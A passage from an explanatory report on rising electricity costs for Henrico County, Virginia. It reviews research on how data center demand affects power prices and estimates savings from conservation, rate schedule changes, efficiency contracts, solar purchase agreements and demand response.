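| Data center needs new plants and wires | $102 million | 9.3 cents |
| Purchased power also becomes more expensive | $105 million | 9.5 cents |

In the second row, the only cost of serving the data center is $4 million for fuel, or 4 cents per kWh. That is less than the 9-cent average, so the average falls. In the third row, the utility also spends $8 million a year on new equipment. The new electricity then costs 12 cents per kWh, so the average rises.

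In the third row, regulators can return everyone else's price to 9 cents by charging the data center the full $12 million. The problem in the last row is harder to fix because the extra demand has also raised the market price of the electricity the utility was already buying for its other customers, at a cost of $3 million. Even if the data center pays its full $12 million cost of service, the other customers, including schools, pay 9.3 cents instead of 9.

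*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) is a Columbia University review of earlier research, and Google's charitable arm helped fund the review. It describes studies that support both outcomes. One found that data centers in Virginia and three other states would either leave retail rates unchanged through 2030 or pay more than the extra cost of serving them. A typical 100 MW data center paid a surplus of about $3.4 million in 2025. If that held for all 4 GW of data center demand that Blackwell reported for Dominion, the surplus would be about $136 million a year. That is almost the same as VEPGA's increase, but Dominion would spread the surplus across all its customers.

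Another analysis in the review found that customers in seven PJM states, including Virginia, paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers. Whether data centers produce a surplus depends heavily on whether an analyst counts such projects as a cost of serving them. Critics argue that utilities often label major power lines and plants as improvements for everyone, which makes the cost of serving data centers look smaller than it is.

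### The state's 2024 study and its forecasts

The most detailed study of Virginia is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by JLARC, the legislature's research agency. JLARC commissioned a demand forecast from the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center and hired E3, the consultancy that later worked for CloudHQ, to model the grid and check Dominion's rates.

JLARC concluded that data centers were paying their full cost of service. E3 had independently divided Dominion's costs among customer classes and got nearly the same result as the company. Both assigned 26% of generation costs to the class that contained most data centers. E3 assigned that class 18% of transmission costs and households 53%, while Dominion assigned them 16% and 55%.

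The class also contained factories and other large businesses, so a fair total for the class didn't prove that its data centers were paying as much as the others. Dominion's later cost study separated out the data centers and showed that they still covered their costs, so it doesn't overturn JLARC's conclusion. But it also showed a low return for them, which weakens the claim that they were subsidizing others.

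JLARC explained that new customers, even large ones, had not historically raised other customers' costs because they arrived gradually and the system had room for them. Virginia's electricity use was essentially flat from 2006 to 2020. But JLARC forecast that demand would double within ten years if nothing limited growth, and that data centers would raise household bills even if regulators kept dividing costs fairly.

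| Extra cost per month for a typical household | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the forecast demand growth | $6 to $7 | $14 |
| All of the forecast demand growth | $22 to $23 | $33 to $37 |

These amounts are in 2024 dollars and cover only generation and transmission, for which a typical household paid $90 a month in 2023. The higher figure in each range generally applies if utilities also meet Virginia's clean energy requirements.

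Two years later, the demand forecast is still plausible but looks high. It assumed no limits on growth, and JLARC doubted that utilities could build enough to meet that demand. Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024) reported the forecast as a near-tripling of demand by 2040, but the state's October 2026 energy plan projects only a doubling by 2050.

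PJM (2026) lowered its regional forecast of summer peak demand by about 3,700 MW for 2027 and about 4,600 MW for 2029, compared with its forecast a year earlier, but raised its expected growth over 20 years from 2.0% to 2.4% a year. The American Public Power Association attributes the near-term cuts to stricter checks on data center requests and to new forecasts for the economy and electric vehicles. The EIA notes that PJM still expects Dominion's zone to add more peak demand by 2030 than any other zone.

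JLARC was too optimistic about supply. It cited a PJM projection that the region could be 1,663 MW short of capacity by 2029/30. PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28, two years earlier, fell about 6,600 MW short of its requirement, or about four times as much. The two figures may not measure the shortage in exactly the same way.

The cost forecast is harder to check before 2030. Household bills have risen by about $30 in one year, more than JLARC's worst case for 2030, but that increase includes gas prices, local wires and inflation, which JLARC left out. Its worst case would add roughly $3 to the monthly bill each year, or about 2% of a $150 bill. Even very rapid data center growth would therefore have raised prices steadily rather than by a quarter at once. JLARC also warned that a utility that imports more power is more exposed to price spikes, which is much closer to what happened to Dominion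 in January 2026.

### What happened to prices in other states

National studies mostly found that growing demand had lowered prices, at least until 2024. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared states from 2019 to 2024. Inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank. The American Public Power Association reports that this relationship held up in regressions that tested several possible causes at once.

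That does not prove that growth made electricity cheaper. Data center companies look for places where they expect power to stay cheap, so low prices could have caused the growth. PJM also appears to be an exception. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that the Berkeley laboratory's results did not hold there.

Watten and colleagues used the 1947 federal highway plan to try to isolate the effect of data centers on household electricity prices from 2015 to 2024. Fiber-optic cables often run along interstate highways, and data centers are built near the cables. States that received more highway miles in the plan therefore tend to have more data centers today, for reasons unrelated to current electricity prices. The estimate adjusts for each state's population and the size of its economy.

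Three researchers found that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, had price increases close to the national average. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, but they are open about the limits of their results. Simpler comparisons and a test of year-to-year changes showed almost no effect.

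They also estimate that data centers lowered the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. They got that number by applying the effect they found for the whole decade to its last five years. Their separate estimate for those five years is half as large, which would make the reduction about 3%.

Costs that cross state lines are a bigger problem for applying this finding to Henrico. A data center in Virginia can raise capacity prices throughout PJM, so customers in Pennsylvania pay more too and Virginia looks no worse by comparison. Watten and colleagues found no statistically significant effects on neighboring states, but they acknowledge that their test was weak. Their data also end in 2024, before the capacity price increase reached the market. They warn that shortages of gas turbines, transformers and other equipment could reverse the effect they found.

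Studies of smaller areas do link data centers to higher prices. A Georgia Tech working paper that E3 cites found a small average increase in retail rates in a group of U.S. counties after their first data centers arrived. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report an analysis that found wholesale prices up to 20% higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away. The higher prices are probably due to crowded transmission lines, a local effect that a statewide average does not show.

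The trend in national electricity prices also changed after most of these studies ended. In 2025 the average household price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Virginia was among the states where inflation-adjusted prices had been falling and then rose. The timing fits a power system that has run out of spare capacity, but the costs of fuel and grid repairs were also rising.

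The newest study, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), models much faster growth in Texas. It assumes developers complete all 371 data center projects they have announced, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030. Household electricity would then cost 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices would account for 68% of that increase and new transmission for the other 32%.

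The increase would fall to 0.92 cents if companies could build new gas plants next to the data centers. It also varies with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five years of conditions that Zhou and colleagues tested. Building only a quarter of the planned data centers would cause 60% of the increase in wholesale prices.

Texas has no capacity auction like PJM's, and its households buy power under different rules, so these numbers do not apply to Virginia. The split between wholesale prices and transmission is still relevant to Henrico because Virginia's new rules mostly make data centers pay for lines, substations and plants. If most of the cost reaches other customers through the market price of electricity, as it does in this model, those rules would not address that part, and VEPGA's members would pay it through their fuel charge.

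## What saving electricity can achieve

At Vithoulkas's figure of $150 to $300 a year per space heater, Henrico would have to unplug about 17,000 to 33,000 heaters to offset the $5 million increase. Removing 1,000 would save $150,000 to $300,000, or 3% to 6% of the increase.

His cost per heater is plausible, though the top of the range is high. In a proposal in Henrico County's *Solar Power Purchase Agreement Services* (2025), a solar company assumed that the county paid 11 cents per kWh for grid power. A 25% increase would bring that to 13.75 cents, so a 1.5 kW heater running at full power for eight hours would cost $1.65 a day. The total would reach $150 after about four months of workdays and $300 after almost nine. Many heaters would cost less because their thermostats switch them off part of the time.

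### Why using 20% less may not be enough

If Henrico paid only for the kilowatt-hours it used, it could offset a 25% price increase by using 20% less, because 80% of the electricity at 125% of the price costs the same as before. But larger buildings also pay for their peak load. Dominion Energy's *Schedule 10 Data* describes this load, for large business customers, as an average over 30 minutes. High use during one half hour on a hot afternoon can therefore raise the whole month's bill.

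A hypothetical school on older Dominion schedules for ordinary businesses, whose prices differ from VEPGA's, would pay a peak charge of $8.737 per kW in the more expensive season, plus $4.048 in added charges, according to OpenEI, a public database of utility rates. The price of energy falls as a building uses more of it for each kilowatt of peak load. Including added charges, OpenEI lists 8.4 cents per kWh for the first 150 kWh per kW, 6.6 cents for the next 150 and 5.2 cents for the 150 after that.

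| The school's month | Peak load | Energy used | Peak charge | Energy charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings | 400 kW | 120,000 kWh | $5,114 | $8,979 | $14,093 |
| Lights and computers off at night | 400 kW | 114,000 kWh | $5,114 | $8,586 | $13,700 |
| Less air conditioning on ten hot afternoons | 360 kW | 119,200 kWh | $4,603 | $8,666 | $13,268 |

In the second row, the staff switch off 20 kW of lights and computers that used to run for ten hours every night. The school uses 5% less energy but saves only $393, or 2.8% of its bill, because its peak load doesn't change.

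In the third row, the school reduces its air conditioning by 40 kW for two hours on each of the ten hottest afternoons. It saves $825, more than twice as much, although its energy use falls by less than 1%. The peak charge falls by $511, and most of the other $313 comes from moving some energy use into the cheaper price bands. But the school has to keep its load down on every hot afternoon, because a single half hour at 400 kW would bring back the full peak charge.

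Switching off the lights saves more money under Henrico's new fuel charge than at these older prices. If the fuel charge rises by about 2 cents per kWh, the school saves another $120 a month by switching them off at night, but only another $16 by doing so in the afternoons. The increase due in July 2027 is also mostly for fuel, so each kilowatt-hour saved will then be worth even more.

If the school's bill rises by 25%, divided between fuel and other charges as in the VEPGA contract, each kilowatt-hour it saves is worth about 9 cents. To cancel the increase without lowering its peak load, the school would have to use about a third less energy. A 20% cut in energy use would be enough only if its peak load also fell by 20%.

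Customers with higher peaks can save even less money at night. OpenEI lists an energy price of about 2.9 cents per kWh for one time period in a 2024 Dominion schedule for businesses with peaks above 500 kW. At that price, the 6,000 kWh the school saves at night would be worth $174.

### When a lower peak does not lower the bill

VEPGA's contract also lets Dominion set a minimum demand for some accounts, and Dominion charges for that minimum even if the building's load stays lower. If the invented school had a minimum of 380 kW, lowering its peak from 400 to 360 kW would save $256 in peak charges instead of $511, because reductions below 380 kW would save nothing on that part of the bill.

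The minimum can be too high from the day a building opens. Burr and Lord describe cases in which this happened because Dominion insisted on a larger transformer than the customer thought it needed. Since July 2026, a customer who disagrees can object in writing before authorizing the work. If the expected load never appears and Dominion finds that it made an error, it must lower the minimum for free and correct past bills.

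Henrico therefore has to object while it is planning a building, because once the transformer is in place, a school that is more efficient than expected may have no way to lower its minimum.

### How much the staff could save

Vithoulkas's five steps affect only part of a building's electricity use. Employees can switch off lights, computers, chargers and heaters, but central systems usually control the air conditioning and ventilation. If lights and plugged-in devices used 40% of a building's electricity and staff cut that share by a tenth, the building's total use would fall by 4%.

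The table applies different reductions to Henrico's new bill of about $25 million. The last column assumes that the county's buildings have bills like the invented school's and that their peak loads do not change.

| Reduction in the county's use | Saving if the whole bill varied with use | Saving if peak loads stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| 3% | $750,000 | $460,000 |
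| 5% | $1.25 million | $770,000 |
| 20% | $5 million | $3.1 million |

A reduction of 1% to 5% would offset between 3% and 15% of the increase. If the county's budget is only $1 million short, a 5% reduction would cover about three-quarters of the gap at almost no cost to the county.

The county gave its office workers similar advice in 2023, so anyone who followed it has less left to save. Habits can also fade, but timers and motion sensors keep switching off lights after people have forgotten the email.

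Comparing this year's bills with last year's would not show whether the request worked, since a mild winter or a new school could easily change the county's use by a few percent. Half-hourly meter readings are more useful because they show how much electricity a building uses when it is empty. If Henrico's staff are shutting down their computers, electricity use at 2 am should fall. The Virginia Beach schools have collected half-hourly readings from Dominion since 2020, according to *VBCPS 2023 Update* (Hersey, 2023), a presentation by the school system's sustainability officer.

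Savings would also be limited if all of VEPGA's members cut their electricity use together. Dominion would buy less fuel, but it would still pay for the same plants and wires, so it could ask for higher base rates in the next contract. Lowering peak demand would help more, because Dominion could buy less capacity.

### Changing the rate schedule

Changing a building's rate schedule can sometimes save more money than using less electricity. Dominion Energy lists seven VEPGA schedules, including one for all-electric buildings, one for water and sewage pumping, and one with variable prices for large accounts. Another is for buildings with thermal storage, which can chill water or make ice at night and use it for cooling the next day.

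Virginia Beach had the energy company NORESCO compare four of these schedules using half-hourly readings from five schools. Hersey reported that all five would save money by switching, with guaranteed savings totaling $192,600 in one year. That averages about $38,500 per school, which by Vithoulkas's figures is what a school would save by unplugging 130 to 260 heaters.

Those savings depended on 2023 prices, and other schools may already be on their cheapest schedule. But Henrico can find out without paying for its own study, because Dominion has to send comparisons to members that would save enough by switching. The county should check again after making other improvements, since lowering a building's peak demand can change which schedule is cheapest.

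### Lighting, heating and cooling

New equipment can save much more electricity than employees can by switching things off, but it takes years to pay for itself.

Loudoun County Public Schools' *ESPC Case Study* (2025) describes a $1.95 million project at Simpson Middle School that included LED lighting and 593 kW of solar panels. The guaranteed savings are $2.45 million over 20 years, an average of $122,500 a year, so the project would pay for itself in about 16 years.

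Page County's schools signed a $7.5 million contract for new lighting, automated energy monitoring, and heating and cooling equipment. According to Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental agency, they expected to save $10.2 million over 15 years, or $680,000 a year. At that rate, the savings would repay the contract in about 11 years, not counting interest. On the same terms, Henrico would have to spend about $55 million to save $5 million a year.

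The comparison makes some of this work look worse than it is. Page County replaced outdated boilers and rooftop units that would eventually have needed replacing anyway. For such equipment, the relevant cost is the extra price of a more efficient model, which a school can recover much sooner. Loudoun County Public Schools want their energy upgrades to pay for themselves, but they replace worn-out systems to extend a building's life and improve its efficiency.

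Higher electricity prices also shorten the payback period. If all of Page County's savings rose by 25%, its project would pay for itself in under nine years. The actual effect would be smaller, because some of the savings may come from boiler fuel and some from electricity charges that rise more slowly.

Some efficiency work is much cheaper. NASEO (2017), the association of state energy officials, reported that U.S. utilities' efficiency programs cost an average of 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour saved in 2014. That figure is out of date, but even at twice the cost, such work would roughly break even for the invented school, which saves 9 cents for each kilowatt-hour it avoids using.

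Henrico can have energy-saving work done without having all the money up front or taking all of the risk. The Virginia Department of Energy's *Energy Savings Performance Contracting* describes a program in which any public body can choose from a list of approved contractors who guarantee the savings. The state helps for free, including with checking the results afterward. The guarantee is valuable only if the county checks the results, which usually requires agreeing with the contractor on how to adjust for weather and changes in the building's use.

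Streetlights will become more efficient without any effort from staff. Burr and Lord write that Dominion will replace mercury vapor and metal halide lamps with LEDs over four years, starting in July 2026. This could partly offset the above-average increase in streetlight rates for members that still have many of the older lamps.

### What Henrico has built, and what more solar could save

Some county buildings have rooftop solar panels, according to the Henrico Citizen. These panels and the county's LEED-certified buildings already lower Henrico's usual bill. They help offset the new increase only in that each kilowatt-hour the panels produce now replaces more expensive electricity.

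In August 2025, the county signed a contract with a Dominion affiliate that could add solar panels at five more sites. The company would own and maintain the panels, and the county would buy their electricity for up to 25 years. The county can renew the contract each year through 2030. Two of the sites, Jackson Davis and R.C. Longan elementary schools, were not due to reopen in new buildings until fall 2026, so panels there could not have lowered the bill when the new rates began.

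The table shows the company's proposed prices, which would rise by 1% a year. The last column compares them with grid power that starts at 11 cents and rises by 3% a year.

| Site | Size | Electricity in the first year | Starting price per kWh | Result over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermitage career center | 264 kW | 372,045 kWh | 10.4 cents | saves $365,211 |
| Jackson Davis Elementary | 327 kW | 447,879 kWh | 10.7 cents | saves $404,208 |
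| R.C. Longan Elementary | 325 kW | 445,568 kWh | 10.7 cents | saves $402,121 |
| Virginia Randolph Academy | 327 kW | 411,768 kWh | 11.7 cents | saves $262,993 |
| Government center parking deck | 907 kW | 1,250,064 kWh | 16.8 cents | costs $883,411 |

The parking deck is expensive because it needs a steel structure to hold the panels. For the two elementary schools, the company also offered larger systems at slightly higher prices. The larger systems would have required a study of the local grid, and every $10,000 of upgrades beyond the first $16,000 would have added 0.22 cents to the price.

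The four schools would save only about $2,000 altogether in the first year at the 11-cent grid price, or about $48,000 at 13.75 cents. But solar panels may not lower a building's peak charge, because clouds can shade them during the busiest half hour. If each kilowatt-hour of solar power saved only 9 cents, as at the invented school, the four schools would lose about $32,000 in the first year. Under the company's assumptions about future prices, the panels would start to save money after about ten years.

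Either way, the effect on this year's budget is small. Solar panels at the four schools would produce about 1.7 million kWh, less than 1% of the county's electricity use, assuming it pays an average of 11 cents per kWh. The main advantage is protection from later price increases, since the price of the solar power rises by only 1% a year, however much Dominion pays for gas.

The county planned to keep the renewable energy certificates, which entitle it to say it uses solar power. The company offered to lower its price by 1.9 cents per kWh in return for them. Accepting the offer would save the four schools another $32,000 in the first year, enough to cancel the loss in the less favorable case.

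Virginia Beach has had better results. Hersey reported in 2023 that the city's schools paid 9.4 cents for solar power and 13.5 cents for power from Dominion, and expected to save $3.125 million over 25 years. The savings may be smaller if 13.5 cents is an average that includes peak charges. A case before the SCC had delayed construction at three more sites.

VEPGA's contracts have made such projects easier. An earlier contract let public bodies use solar purchase agreements and net metering on the same terms as ordinary customers, according to Canary Media's *Contract deal lifts Virginia utility's cap on public entities' solar aspirations*. Net metering credits a building for surplus power it sends to the grid. The new contract keeps Dominion's revised net metering rules from applying to members before July 2028. It also exempts solar connections that Dominion approved by July 1, 2026, from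 standby charges, which customers with their own generation pay to keep grid power available. Henrico's later projects may not be exempt, and the bid's 25-year savings do not account for a standby charge.

### Getting paid to use less at peak times

Public bodies in Virginia can also earn money by agreeing to use less electricity when the grid is under strain or prices are high. The company CPower runs the program for the state. According to Virginia DEQ, the program generated more than $20 million in revenue over three years.

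If Henrico's buildings resemble the invented school, their peaks add up to about 50 MW. At the current capacity price of $329.17 per megawatt per day, a promise to cut 10% of that, or 5 MW, would be worth roughly $600,000 a year before CPower's share and PJM's deductions for reliability. Even after those deductions, the county could earn nearly as much by reducing air conditioning on a few afternoons as it would save if its staff used 5% less electricity all year.

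But many of the county's buildings are schools, which use less power in summer, when PJM is most likely to call for cuts. PJM's emergency cuts on July 3, 2026 came during the summer break and on the Friday before Independence Day weekend, so buildings that were already closed had little left to switch off. Offices and water pumps could be more useful if the county can reduce their load without interrupting services.

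Some accounts may also lose access to these payments. Dominion Energy bars customers on Schedule 10 from PJM's programs for reducing demand. Burr and Lord report that Schedule 132, VEPGA's variable-price schedule for large accounts, will be revised to resemble Schedule 10 from July 2028. If the same restriction applies, buildings on Schedule 132 would have to choose between its prices and PJM's payments. Dominion agreed to meet with VEPGA's members by September 2026 about a virtual power plant but did not promise to create one. Such a program coordinates many small batteries and flexible devices as if they were one plant.
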